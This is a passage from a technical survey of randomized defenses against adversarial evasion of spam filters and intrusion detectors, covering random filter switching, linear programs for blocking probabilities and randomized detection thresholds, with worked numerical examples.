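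Equal odds are only approximately optimal when the filters differ. In the invented example with filters A and B, the best odds slightly favored B, although A was the better filter on ordinary mail. This agrees with Colbaugh and Glass's point about favorites, but equal odds did slightly worse than the best odds. Later versions of the theorem are more carefully worded. Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), in *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, state that equal odds are optimal if attackers adapt well or the filters are equally good, and nearly optimal as these conditions are relaxed. Colbaugh and Glass (2013), in *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries*, also describe the strategy as "optimal or nearly optimal".

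### What the random switching achieved

For their spam tests, Colbaugh and Glass used 1,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages. They trained one filter on all 20 features and two others on random selections of 10. They then computed the best attack against the 20-feature filter and the best attack against random alternation between the other two.

| Accuracy | One filter, all features | Two filters, equal odds |
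|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Best attack | 66.1% | 86.8% |

Equal odds lose 2.2 points of accuracy when there is no attack and gain 20.7 points under attack, so they are better on average if the filter is under attack more than about a tenth of the time.

They also varied the strength of the attack, on a scale where 1 was the largest shift they had seen in real spam. At strength 1, the two filters used at equal odds were right about 90% of the time, and a single naive Bayes filter about 65%. At strength 1.5, the figures were 80% and 54%. Half of the messages were legitimate and the attacker could not alter those, so an accuracy of 54% means most of the spam got through. Using the more accurate filter two thirds of the time worked less well than equal odds, particularly against strong attacks, as the theorem predicts.

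The results for network intrusion were similar. Colbaugh and Glass took 1,000 normal connections and 1,000 denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a server, from a public data set. Two filters with 15 features each stayed above 90% accuracy at every attack strength, while a single filter with all 30 quickly fell to 50%.

These gains are large, but the tests at different strengths compared the random draw with an ordinary naive Bayes filter that ignored the attacker. Colbaugh and Glass already had a fixed filter that accounted for the attacker, but they did not compare the random draw with it. So the tests show that randomizing does much better than a fixed filter that ignores the attacker, but not whether it beats the best fixed filter.

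### Predicting the verdict of two filters

Vorobeychik and Li describe the result on equal odds more narrowly than Colbaugh and Glass do. They treat it as a result about two equally accurate classifiers and set out to cover the general case. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the error rates of the two filters on ordinary mail, with $e_2 < e_1$, and let $p$ be the probability of using filter 1. The disagreement rate $D$ is the share of ordinary messages that the two filters classify differently.

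Suppose that $e_1 = 0.08$, $e_2 = 0.05$ and $D = 0.10$. There are only two possible verdicts, so exactly one filter is wrong whenever they disagree. Filter 1 alone is therefore wrong on 6.5% of messages, filter 2 alone on 3.5%, and both on 1.5%. For the same reason, $D$ can never exceed $e_1 + e_2$.

Vorobeychik and Li first asked how well an attacker can copy a filter by watching its verdicts. They proved that, when the filter is fixed, if the defender can learn efficiently with a family of models, so can the attacker. The attacker trains on the filter's verdicts instead of the true labels and, with enough verdicts, can copy the filter as closely as desired. Lowd and Meek's earlier algorithms covered only linear classifiers, although their attacker could choose which messages to test.

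If the defender draws afresh for every message, the copy can't be perfect. On the share $1 - D$ of messages where the filters agree, the attacker can predict the verdict with certainty. Where they disagree, a copy of filter 1 is wrong whenever filter 2 is running, with probability $1 - p$, and a copy of filter 2 is wrong with probability $p$. The attacker copies the filter that runs more often, and the error is

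$$D \cdot \min(p,\, 1-p)$$

At equal odds this is 5% in the example. For three or more filters, the corresponding expression is only an upper bound, because a copy that predicts the likelier verdict on each message can do better than a copy of any one filter. Vorobeychik and Li therefore considered only two filters in the rest of the paper, but their later linear program does not have this restriction.

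This quantity measures how hard it is to predict a coin toss. A spammer with full copies of both filters would make exactly the same error, so the quantity is a poor guide to whether the spammer can find a message that gets through. A spammer who sees the same text pass once and fail once learns that the filters disagree about it, and can look for one that both let through.

Vorobeychik and Li used the Enron e-mail collection to test how easily an attacker could copy naive Bayes and SVM filters. The simulated attacker used the same learning algorithm as the defender and trained it on a sample of the defender's decisions. A single SVM was easier to copy than a single naive Bayes filter, mainly because SVMs learn better, which also helps an attacker who trains one.

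They then split the features into two halves, trained a filter on each half, and chose between the filters with equal odds. This made copying considerably less accurate, but the benefit faded as the defender trained on more messages, because filters trained on more data are both right more often and so agree more often. The simulated attacker never tried to get any spam through, so these experiments show only that the verdicts became harder to predict.

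This is also a reason to be cautious about Colbaugh and Glass's results, since they trained on only 2,000 messages. A large mail provider has far more, and two filters trained on that much mail might agree on almost every message. Biggio and colleagues' hundred sets of weights probably also agreed most of the time.

### Weighing unpredictability against accuracy

In Vorobeychik and Li's baseline model, the defender wants the attacker's copy to be poor and its own verdicts to be accurate. A number $b$ between 0 and 1 expresses how much the first aim matters relative to the second. The defender chooses $p$ to maximize

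$$b\,D\min(p,\,1-p) - (1-b)\left[p\,e_1 + (1-p)\,e_2\right]$$

Suppose the defender starts with filter 2 alone and gradually raises $p$. Up to $p = 1/2$, each additional point of probability for filter 1 adds $bD$ in unpredictability and costs $(1-b)(e_1 - e_2)$ in accuracy. Both amounts stay the same along the way, so if the first step is worth taking, all the others are too. Beyond one half, the defender loses on both counts. The solution is therefore

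$$p = \begin{cases} 1/2 & \text{if } bD > (1-b)(e_1 - e_2) \\ 0 & \text{if } bD < (1-b)(e_1 - e_2) \end{cases}$$

and if the two sides are equal, any $p$ from 0 to 1/2 is as good as any other.

In the example, equal odds are best when $0.10\,b > 0.03\,(1-b)$, which means $b$ above about 0.23. As $b$ rises past this value, the defender switches from using filter 2 for everything to choosing a filter by a fair coin toss, and the error rate rises from 5% to 6.5%.

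Vorobeychik and Li found this surprising because in many other randomized security schemes the odds shift gradually toward the better option as its advantage grows. The jump comes from the straight lines in the model, as it did with filters A and B.

The weak point of the baseline is $b$, which sets how the defender trades the attacker's prediction errors against the filter's classification errors. The two kinds of error are not directly comparable, because an attacker's wrong guess matters only if it makes an attack fail. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledged this and went on to model the attacks themselves.

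### Targeted attacks

In a targeted attack, as Vorobeychik and Li use the term, the attacker hand-picks one input that a particular filter misclassifies. It always gets past that filter. If the other filter happens to be running, they assume that it gets through with probability $1 - D$, the rate at which the two filters agree on ordinary mail. The attack then succeeds with probability

$$p + (1-p)(1-D) = 1 - (1-p)D$$

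if it is aimed at filter 1, and with probability $1 - pD$ if it is aimed at filter 2. The attacker does best to aim at whichever filter runs more often, so the success rate is $1 - D\min(p,\,1-p)$. This is lowest at $p = 1/2$, where it is

$$1 - \frac{D}{2}$$

An attacker who maximizes the success rate and one who attacks the filter that best fits the past verdicts both target the filter the defender is more likely to use. The defender should choose the two filters with equal probability, however much better filter 2 is on ordinary mail, because the error rates no longer affect the calculation.

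The coin toss helps very little, though. In the example, it reduces the success rate of a targeted attack from 100% against either filter alone to 95%, but it also lowers accuracy on ordinary mail by 1.5 percentage points.

Equal odds stop fewer targeted attacks when the filters are more accurate. Accurate filters agree on nearly every message, so under this model an attack on one almost certainly works on the other. Because $D$ is at most $e_1 + e_2$, the success rate can't fall below $1 - (e_1 + e_2)/2$. That limit is 93.5% for the error rates in the example, and 99% for two filters that are each wrong on 1% of messages. By this reasoning, the ideal partner for a filter would be its exact opposite, which disagrees with it about every message. Equal odds would then stop half of all targeted attacks but misclassify half of all other messages. Vorobeychik and Li call choosing dissimilar filters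 regardless of quality "clearly unreasonable in practice", and take the result as a sign that targeted attacks are only part of the problem.

The trouble comes from leaving ordinary mail out of the objective. If a share $t$ of the inputs are targeted attacks and the rest are ordinary, the overall error rate is

$$t\left[1 - D\min(p,\,1-p)\right] + (1-t)\left[p\,e_1 + (1-p)\,e_2\right]$$

Minimizing this is the same problem as the baseline with $t$ in place of $b$, so the weight that seemed arbitrary has a natural meaning here. In the example, equal odds are best only if targeted attacks make up more than 23% of all inputs. If letting an attack through does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, a share of about 0.3%, or one input in 330, is enough. A defense contractor could well face targeted attacks at that rate, but someone who gets mainly ordinary spam is unlikely to.

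### Indiscriminate attacks

An indiscriminate attacker cannot hand-pick an input and instead tampers with a broad class of them. Vorobeychik and Li analyzed two versions. In Model I, an attack on filter $h$ causes a share $f_h$ of all inputs to be misclassified, whichever filter is running, and leaves the rest as they were. The defender's error rate is

$$f_h + (1 - f_h)\left[p\,e_1 + (1-p)\,e_2\right]$$

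The odds affect only the second part, which is the error rate on the inputs that the attack missed. If the attacker picks the more damaging attack, the defender cannot change the first part and should minimize the second by using filter 2 alone. If both attacks affect half of the inputs, the error rate in the example is 52.5% with filter 2 alone and 53.25% with equal odds.

There is an exception if the attacker always goes after the likelier filter without considering the damage. The defender can then use equal odds to lure the attacker into attacking filter 1, which is worthwhile if filter 1 is harder to attack. (At exactly equal odds, Vorobeychik and Li assume the attacker chooses filter 1.) The condition is

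$$\frac{2(f_2 - f_1)}{1 - f_1} > \frac{e_1 - e_2}{1 - e_2}$$

They expected $f_1$ and $f_2$ to be about equal in practice, so that filter 2 alone would usually be best. But even a small difference can make equal odds better. In the example, if $f_1$ is 50%, $f_2$ only has to exceed 50.8%. A better reason to disregard this exception is that it only arises if the attacker passes up the more damaging attack.

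In Model II, the attacker can tell to some extent which inputs the attacked filter gets right, and concentrates on those. The attack affects a share $g$ of the inputs that this filter would have classified correctly and a smaller share $f$ of those it would have got wrong. An attack on filter 2 is now a little less harmful if filter 1 is running, because it affects a smaller share of the inputs that only filter 2 gets wrong. These are just 3.5% of the total in the example, so randomizing gains little. Vorobeychik and Li found a stronger case for randomizing than in Model I, but still expected the better filter alone to do best for a wide range of values.

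Their formula for an attack on filter 2 seems to contain a mistake. It subtracts the spared inputs even when filter 2 itself is running, which contradicts the general formula they derived earlier and makes filter 2 look safer than it is. If one corrects this and assumes that both filters are equally easy to attack, a defender facing the more damaging attack should use filter 2 alone when, with the example's numbers,

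$$0.03\,(1-g) \ge 0.035\,(g-f)$$

This holds for an attack with $g = 0.5$ and $f = 0.25$, but not for a stronger and more selective attack with $g = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$. The best strategy there is to use filter 1, the worse of the two, 65% of the time. Doing so lowers the error rate only from 81% to 80%, so the conclusion that randomizing adds little against such attacks still holds after the correction.

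Vorobeychik and Li suggest that ordinary spam tends to be indiscriminate, while spear phishing, in which the attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular person or organization, is more targeted. This seems reasonable for spammers who send everyone the same text without adapting it to the filter, but less so for a spammer who edits each draft until it passes a known filter, as in Dalvi and colleagues' game. That spammer may not care who reads the message, but chooses an input that gets past the filter, which is what a targeted attack means in this model.

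### How often an attack on one filter works on the other

The contrast between targeted and indiscriminate attacks depends largely on how much an attack designed for one filter is assumed to carry over to the other. In Model I, such an attack does the same damage whichever filter is running, so randomizing can't protect the defender, regardless of how the attacker chooses victims. For targeted attacks, the carry-over rate is $1 - D$, or 90% in the example, so randomizing helps slightly.

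Vorobeychik and Li remark in a footnote that measuring disagreement on ordinary inputs makes no difference to their analysis. This is true of the choice of equal odds, which are best whenever an attack on either filter also works on the other at a rate $c$ below 1. The attack then succeeds at a rate of $(1+c)/2$. But the size of the benefit depends entirely on $c$, and so does the paradox about accurate filters.

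There is good reason to doubt that $c$ equals the rate of agreement on ordinary mail. Two good filters agree often mainly because both are right about easy messages, but an attack is by definition a message that one of them gets wrong. In the example, filter 1 is wrong on 8% of ordinary messages and both filters are wrong on 1.5%, so filter 2 misclassifies only 19% of the messages that filter 1 gets wrong, and filter 1 misclassifies 30% of those that filter 2 gets wrong. If attacks resembled these ordinary mistakes, the results would be very different.

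| Carry-over between the filters | Best probability of filter 1 | Success of a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Same as for ordinary mistakes (19% and 30%) | 54% | 62% |
| Same as agreement on ordinary mail (90%) | 50% | 95% |
| Complete | Makes no difference | 100% |

The probabilities in the table are the best ones against attacks, without regard to ordinary mail. In the second row, the worse filter has a probability slightly above one half because an attack on the better filter is more likely to work on both.

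A spammer who edits messages can raise the carry-over rate again, for instance by adding the kind of words that worked against both of Lowd and Meek's filters. Vorobeychik and Li also considered an attacker who knows the correct labels and both families of models, and who finds an input that every filter misclassifies. This attack works whatever the odds of using each filter. They set it aside because it isn't clear how hard such an input is to find.

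Colbaugh and Glass's spam test suggests that how often two filters agree on ordinary mail is a poor guide to how well randomizing between them works. Their two filters, used at equal odds, were wrong on 3.8% of unmodified messages, so they can't have disagreed on more than about 7.6%. If attacks had carried over from one filter to the other as often as the filters agreed, switching between them would have stopped at most about 4% of the attacks that could defeat each filter separately. The actual benefit was much larger, with errors on 13.2% of messages under attack, compared with 33.9% for the single filter. The comparison isn't clean, since the single filter used different features and the attacker could make only a limited shift, though that limit is part of what makes it hard to defeat two filters at once.

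With three or more filters, their similarity to each other also matters. In *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses*, Winterrose, Carter and colleagues (2014) studied this problem for a defender who keeps changing a computer's operating system. They objected that Colbaugh and Glass's attacker could develop attacks only against systems the defender had already shown, so they let their own attacker prepare for any of five systems. An attack written for one system worked on another with a probability equal to the similarity of the two systems' code. Four of the systems were versions of Linux, with similarities to each other between 0.59 and 0.87. The fifth, FreeBSD, had a similarity of less than 0.04 to each of them.

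In simulations where an attacker had to get through three times in a row to earn anything, a fixed rotation through three dissimilar systems worked better than random switching among all five in short contests, but not in long ones. Attackers facing the rotation learned to put a lot of effort into an attack on FreeBSD, because the attacks they had written for Linux were unlikely to work there.

The requirement of three successes in a row doesn't fit spam very well, but the similarity scores are also useful for a single round. If the defender draws each system with probability 1/5, an attack on the Linux version Gentoo succeeds 64% of the time, because it often works on the other three Linux versions. If the defender uses FreeBSD with probability 44% and two of the less similar Linux versions, Fedora and Debian, with probability 28% each, no single attack succeeds more than about 46% of the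 time. Equal odds would likewise be a poor choice for a mail provider with four nearly identical filters and one that works differently.

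## Setting a probability of blocking for every message: Li and Vorobeychik, 2015

In *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, Li and Vorobeychik (2015) have the defender choose the probability of acting on each possible input, for instance by blocking a message or alerting an analyst. In the proposals described so far, the defender instead chooses how often to use each filter from a list.

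Setting a probability for each message covers every mixture of filters. An attacker who sends a message $x$ once cares only about the probability $q(x)$ that it will be flagged, not which filters are in the mixture. Conversely, the defender can turn any set of probabilities into a random choice of filter by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and flagging every message whose $q(x)$ is larger. With $n$ yes-or-no features, the defender therefore needs $2^n$ probabilities instead of odds over all $2^{2^n}$ filters, though $2^n$ is still far too many for a real spam filter.

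### Prediction first, decisions second

Li and Vorobeychik separate two tasks that a classifier usually performs at once. They first train a model on past data to infer what attackers prefer to send. They then set the probability that the system acts on each input, taking into account how attackers will respond and how many inputs the system can handle.

The limit on inputs matters most in intrusion detection, where people have to look at the alerts. If a model flags 5,000 events as suspicious and analysts inspect only the top 1,000, an attacker who knows this can escape inspection by ranking slightly lower. Sandia National Laboratories' *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2016), a summary of a project on the same idea, criticizes machine learning for making predictions without accounting for the costs and constraints of acting on them. It adds that the resulting classifiers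 are usually deterministic, which makes them easy to reverse engineer.

An early form of the second step appears in Vorobeychik (2013), in *Cyber Games*, a set of slides from Sandia. The learned model supplies $p(x)$, the probability that $x$ comes from an attacker. Any learning algorithm that outputs probabilities will do, including naive Bayes. Some attackers are static and keep sending the same thing, because they reuse existing tools or templates. The others are dynamic and respond to the defender. If a dynamic attacker would ideally send $x$ but sends $x'$ instead, the expected payoff is

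$$V(x)\,e^{-\delta\|x-x'\|}\,\bigl(1-q(x')\bigr)$$

Here $V(x)$ is the value of a successful attack, and $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between the two inputs, such as the number of features changed. $\delta$ sets how quickly an attack loses its value as the attacker disguises it. At $\delta=0$ any input serves the attacker as well as the original, and at a very high $\delta$ only the original is useful.

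### The linear program

A linear program is an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear, and standard software can solve quite large ones. The defender's problem takes this form:

$$\max_{q,\,v}\ \sum_x \Bigl[G(x)\,(1-p(x))\,(1-q(x)) - p(x)\bigl(P_S V(x)(1-q(x)) + P_A\,v(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

subject to

$$v(x) \ge V(x)\,e^{-\delta\|x-x'\|}(1-q(x')) \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

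$$\sum_x q(x) \le c\,|X|, \qquad 0 \le q(x) \le 1$$

The first term of the objective is the benefit of letting legitimate inputs through, where $G(x)$ is the value of each. The second is the damage from attacks, where $P_S$ and $P_A$ are the shares of static and dynamic attackers. The variable $v(x)$ is the best payoff available to a dynamic attacker who prefers $x$. The first constraint makes $v(x)$ at least as large as the payoff from every alternative $x'$. Because the defender wants $v(x)$ to be small, it equals the largest of these payoffs at the optimum. The budget constraint limits the defender to acting on at most a share $c$ of the inputs in the set $X$, on average.

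One linear program is enough because the defender loses whatever a dynamic attacker gains by choosing a better disguise. An attacker who weakens an attack to get it through also does less damage. The game isn't zero-sum overall because legitimate traffic has value, but the attacker's choice doesn't affect that value. So the best blocking probabilities are the same whether or not the defender commits first, as in a Stackelberg game.

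Li and Vorobeychik also give conditions under which a fixed rule is optimal. If all attackers are static and there is no budget, the defender should flag every input for which $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold, because flagging $x$ improves the objective whenever $p(x)V(x)$ is greater than $(1-p(x))G(x)$. With a budget, the defender should flag the inputs above the threshold in descending order of $p(x)$ until the budget runs out. The last input may be flagged with a fractional probability if too little budget remains, but neither rule is otherwise random, so the reason to randomize comes entirely from attackers who respond to the defender's rule.

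### An example with two features

Suppose a security analyst can inspect one in four e-mails, and each e-mail either has or lacks an attachment and has or lacks a link. The four combinations are equally common. Attackers would like to use both features, and giving up either one reduces the value of the attack by 20%. A successful attack is worth 1, all attackers are dynamic, and inspecting a harmless e-mail has no downside except the analyst's time.

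The best fixed rule is to inspect every e-mail with both features. The attacker then leaves out the link and gets a payoff of 0.8. The linear program gives these probabilities instead:

| E-mail has | Probability of inspection | Value of the attack if it gets through | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment and link | 11/27 (41%) | 1 | 0.593 |
| Attachment only | 7/27 (26%) | 0.8 | 0.593 |
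| Link only | 7/27 (26%) | 0.8 | 0.593 |
| Neither | 2/27 (7%) | 0.64 | 0.593 |

The attacker now gets the same payoff from all four versions, about a quarter less than before. The analyst spends most of the time on the attacker's favorite version but inspects the disguised ones often enough that the attacker gains nothing by switching to them.

But if nobody evades, the fixed rule catches every attack and the random one catches 41%. Randomizing loses far more accuracy here than in the two-filter examples, because the tight budget forces the analyst to take inspections away from the most suspicious e-mails. When some attackers are static and others dynamic, the fixed rule is best if fewer than 71% are dynamic, and the probabilities in the table are best if more than 80% are. Between those two figures, the best policy is to inspect 60% of the e-mails with both features, 20% of those with just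 one, and none of the rest.

Randomizing can help even without a budget. Suppose instead that a spam filter blocks messages automatically, and that blocking a legitimate message does as much harm as letting a full-value attack through. Nine in ten messages with both features are attacks, and all other messages are legitimate. If every attacker is dynamic, the filter should block messages with both features only 20% of the time. At that rate, the attacker does equally well by sending the original message or dropping one feature. Blocking more of the messages with both features would stop more legitimate mail without reducing the attacker's best payoff. To reduce that payoff, the filter would also have to block the disguised versions, which would stop too much legitimate mail.

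### Too many messages

The example needs four inspection probabilities. With 20 features, there are about a million, and the first constraint covers about a trillion pairs $x, x'$. With 100 features, there are about $10^{30}$ probabilities.

In the 2013 version, the set $X$ could be a sample of inputs or a batch waiting for a decision. But a program that runs over a sample assigns no probability to any other message and considers only the disguises in the sample. Vorobeychik called this assumption problematic and proposed looking for a family of functions that could approximate $q(x)$, and the 2015 paper uses parity functions for this.

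A parity function looks at some set $S$ of features. It equals 1 if an even number of them are present and −1 if an odd number are. Any $q$ on binary features is a weighted sum of such functions:

$$q(x) = \sum_S \alpha_S\,(-1)^{\sum_{j\in S} x_j}$$

There are as many sets $S$ as possible messages, so writing $q$ this way reduces the number of variables only if most of the sets are dropped. With 100 features, for example, only 5,051 parity functions look at two features or fewer. Li and Vorobeychik developed a method for estimating a small set of parity functions, which they call a parity basis. The variables of the linear program are then the weights $\alpha_S$, and the formula gives a probability for every message, including ones that nobody has sent yet.

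In the e-mail example, the weight is 1/4 for the empty set, −1/12 for the attachment, −1/12 for the link, and −1/108 for the two together. The last weight is so small that the defender can drop it. The inspection probabilities then become 42%, 25%, 25% and 8%, which use the same budget. The attacker's best payoff rises only from 0.593 to 0.6.

Not every rule can be compressed this well. If the best rule blocks only one exact combination of features, all $2^n$ weights are equally large, and no short list of them approximates the rule well. The method should work better when the probability of blocking changes gradually as features are added or removed. A shortened sum can also give values below 0 or above 1 for some messages, so the program still has to keep the probabilities in that range.

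### Adding the attacker's responses one at a time

Even with fewer variables, the program still has a constraint for every possible disguise. Li and Vorobeychik used constraint generation to handle them. The algorithm first solves the program with only a few of the constraints, then computes the attacker's best response to the solution. If the solution violates the constraint for that response, the algorithm adds the constraint and solves the program again. It can stop when the program already includes the constraint for the best response.

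In the e-mail example, one can start with a program that assumes attackers always send both features:

| Round | Version added to the program | Payoff the program predicts | Attacker's actual best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attachment and link | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Attachment only | 0.444 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Link only | 0.571 | 0.64 |
| 4 | Neither | 0.593 | 0.593 |

In the first round, the analyst inspects every e-mail with both features and expects to stop all attacks. The attacker responds by dropping the link, so the second program guards against that too, and the attacker drops the attachment instead. Until the last round, the program predicts too high a payoff because it leaves out some of the attacker's options. The true optimum lies between the predicted and actual payoffs, so after the third round the defender knows that it is between 0.571 and 0.64 and could stop there.

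All four constraints mattered in this example, but with more features most would not. An attack that loses 20% of its value with every change is worth at most 0.512 after three changes, so an attacker who can get 0.593 by other means will never make three changes, even if the defender lets all such messages through.

The difficult step is finding the attacker's best response, which can itself require searching through $2^n$ messages. Li and Vorobeychik describe their algorithm's decisions as near-optimal.

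### Tests on four years of spam

Vorobeychik tested the 2013 version on TREC e-mail collections from 2005 to 2008, half spam and half legitimate mail. In the first experiment, the defender trained on mail from 2005 and applied the optimized probabilities to mail from all four years. This improved on the baseline by 10% to 20%. Nobody was trying to evade this filter, but the later spam includes any changes real spammers had made since 2005. The result is encouraging because a defense against evasion could easily have done worse than an ordinary filter here, as it does in the e-mail example.

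In the second experiment, a simulated attacker chose the version of each message with the highest expected payoff. The optimized probabilities did nearly 100% better than the alternatives in some cases, even when $p(x)$ came from naive Bayes. But a relative gain this large may bring little practical benefit if the alternative filter had almost stopped working.

### If the attacker model is wrong

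The defender has to know how much a successful attack is worth, how fast disguise reduces its value, and what share of attackers respond. Vorobeychik tested the optimized probabilities with errors of about 30% in the attacker model's parameters, and with an attacker whose payoff declined polynomially with distance instead of exponentially, and neither change made much difference.

The e-mail example is similar. Suppose $\delta$ is really 30% lower than the analyst believes, so that each change reduces the attacker's payoff by about 14% of the attack's value instead of 20%. With the probabilities in the table, the attacker's payoff is then 0.678. An analyst who knew the true $\delta$ could reduce this to 0.638, but the best fixed rule would allow 0.855. The defender therefore loses much less from the error than it gains from randomizing.

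A mistake about what attackers want could do more harm than a mistake about a parameter. The model treats each attack in the past data as what its sender would ideally send, which is reasonable if nothing constrained the attacker at the time. But if a filter was already running, spammers had probably adapted to it, and the training data contain their disguised messages instead of the ones they would have preferred to send. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Loiseau and Roussillon, 2021) later studied a defender who does not know the attacker's objective.

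The program also assumes that attackers know $q(x)$ exactly, an assumption Vorobeychik wanted to relax. The assumption is cautious, since knowing less never helps the attacker.

### Fixed filters that anticipate evasion

Li and Vorobeychik also worked on fixed filters that account for the attacker's response. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018), the defender picks the linear filter with the lowest loss after each attacker has rewritten their message in response to it. The exact method again uses constraint generation, but it needs a mixed-integer program, which is generally much harder to solve than a linear program.

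Their faster alternative is retraining. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) had already proposed it for arbitrary learning algorithms in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. The defender trains a filter, works out how attackers would evade it, adds the evasive messages to the training data, and trains again. If this process converges, the training data contain every best response to the final filter, along with some evasive messages from earlier rounds. The loss on the training data is then an upper bound on the loss under attack.

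In tests on spam and handwritten digits, the exact method did significantly better than several other defenses against evasion. Retraining did nearly as well and could handle much larger problems. Li and Vorobeychik found that the approach was also robust to errors in the attacker model, so a defense can have this robustness without randomizing its decisions. Some of the gain over an ordinary filter in the 2013 tests may also come from anticipating the attacker, which doesn't require randomness.

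A fixed filter also gives attackers no reason to resend a message. The linear program leaves out this advantage because it allows each attacker only one attempt. In the e-mail example, if the filter makes a new random draw for every e-mail, an attacker who uses both features has a 59% chance of getting through with one copy and an 83% chance with two.

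## Randomizing the detection threshold: Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014

A defender who has only one trained detector can still randomize by varying its threshold. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014) used game theory to compute each threshold's probability from the detector's ROC curve and both sides' payoffs. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio later proved that, in a related game, a defender needs only threshold rules.

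### An attack just below the threshold

In the paper's running example, an attacker tries to break into a server by guessing passwords. An intrusion detection system counts login attempts per second and alerts the defender if the count exceeds a threshold. A low threshold causes many false alarms, because legitimate users forget their passwords, and a high one lets the attacker make many guesses undetected.

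The usual way to choose a threshold is to minimize the expected cost of errors on past data. In an example from Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (2001), legitimate events outnumber attacks five to one and both kinds of error cost the same. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false positives brings at least five points of detection. If a missed attack costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, a gain of 0.2 points is enough.

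This calculation assumes that attackers will keep behaving as they did before. But an attacker who knows that the threshold is ten attempts per second can make exactly ten, and the detector will never catch them.

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, had already used game theory to tune detectors, and found that it usually costs firms less than the ordinary method. According to Lisý and colleagues, though, models of this kind still used a single fixed threshold. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2012), in *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game*, had the defender draw a threshold at random from a set, with equal odds. Their defender had to tell spies from spammers by the number of attacks on a file server, and their model did not use ROC curves.

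### Both sides pick a threshold

In Lisý and colleagues' game, the defender picks a threshold $t_d$ between 0 and 1 and catches every attack stronger than $t_d$. The attacker picks a threshold $t_a$ and launches the strongest attack that $t_a$ would let through. The attack succeeds if $t_a \le t_d$. A successful attack earns the attacker a reward $r(t_a)$, which never falls as the attack gets stronger, and a failed one incurs a penalty $p$. The attacker can also choose not to attack, for a payoff of zero.

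The defender always pays a background cost,

$$c_b(t_d) = \mathrm{FP}(t_d)\,C_{FP} + \bigl(1-\mathrm{TP}(t_d)\bigr)\,C_{FN}(t_d)$$

where FP and TP are the false positive and detection rates on the ROC curve, and $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ are the costs of a false alarm and a missed attack. This covers false alarms and attackers who do not adapt. If the adaptive attack succeeds, the defender also pays $A\,C_{FN}(t_a)$, where $A$ is the number of adaptive attackers for each one who does not adapt.

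Suppose the defender uses a low threshold $L$ with probability $\pi$ and a high threshold $H$ otherwise. An attack just strong enough for $L$ always succeeds. One that only $H$ lets through earns $(1-\pi)\,r(H) - \pi p$ on average, so the attacker settles for the weaker attack if

$$\pi \ge \frac{r(H)-r(L)}{r(H)+p}$$

If the strong attack is worth 8, the weak one 3, and the penalty is 2, the defender has to use the low threshold half of the time. If the penalty is 20, using it 18% of the time is enough. Lisý and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the penalty from 0.1 to 20 on a real ROC curve. Higher penalties let the defender use the second threshold less often and reduced the defender's losses. At penalties of 5 or more, attackers stopped attacking if the defender used the lowest threshold often enough.

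### A case that needs infinitely many thresholds

Lisý and colleagues constructed a case in which no randomization over a finite set of thresholds is optimal. A false alarm and a missed attack each have a cost of 1, and adaptive attackers outnumber non-adaptive ones two to one. The false positive rate at threshold $t$ is $1-t$. The detector catches all non-adaptive attacks at thresholds up to 1/2 and fewer above that. The background cost, which comes from false alarms and missed non-adaptive attacks, therefore falls from 1 at $t=0$, where the detector flags everything, to 0.5 at $t=1/2$, and then rises again.

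A successful adaptive attack costs the defender 2, however weak it is, so the defender's priority is to make attacking worthless. The penalty is 1 and the reward is $1+t$. If $D(t)$ is the probability that the threshold lies at or below $t$, an attack of strength $t$ earns

$$\bigl(1-D(t)\bigr)(1+t) - D(t)$$

on average. This is zero when

$$D(t) = \frac{t+1}{t+2}$$

At these odds, an attacker gains nothing from any attack. The model assumes that an indifferent attacker does what is best for the defender, which here means not attacking. Since $D(0) = 1/2$ and $D(1/2) = 3/5$, the defender uses threshold 0 half of the time and spreads another 10% over the thresholds between 0 and 1/2. The defender uses threshold 1/2 the remaining 40% of the time, because higher thresholds have a higher background cost.

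| Defender's strategy | Do adaptive attackers attack? | Defender's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | Yes | 2.5 |
| Always 0 | No | 1 |
| 0 (60%) or 1/2 (40%) | No | 0.8 |
| 0 (55.6%), 1/4 (4.4%) or 1/2 (40%) | No | 0.789 |
| Optimal odds over all thresholds from 0 to 1/2 | No | 0.777 |

With any finite list of thresholds, the defender can always do slightly better by adding one between two neighbors and moving some probability to it from the lower neighbor. This reduces false alarms without making any attack profitable. But the gains soon become tiny, and two thresholds already achieve about 90% of the possible saving over the best fixed threshold.

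In this example, the optimal mixture is much less accurate than a fixed threshold of 1/2 if attackers don't adapt. Its loss is 0.777 rather than 0.5, and it flags 78% of legitimate events.

Lisý and colleagues also proved that a finite list of thresholds comes close to the optimum if the defender's costs change little from one to the next. They estimated that about 120 thresholds guarantee a result within 5% of the optimum for typical curves. A laptop could compute the Stackelberg equilibrium for 100 thresholds in ten seconds.

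To shorten the list, they proposed discarding any threshold whose background cost alone exceeds the total cost of the best fixed threshold under attack. Their argument works for a Nash equilibrium, but it seems to fail when the defender commits first, because a high-cost threshold can still help deter attacks. If a false alarm costs 3.5 in the constructed case, the best fixed policy is to flag nothing, at a cost of 3. The rule would discard flagging everything, which costs 3.5. But a defender who flags everything two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise deters every attack, at an average cost of 2.67. This problem should not affect the main experiments, because they covered the whole range of false positive rates.

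### Mending a dent in the ROC curve

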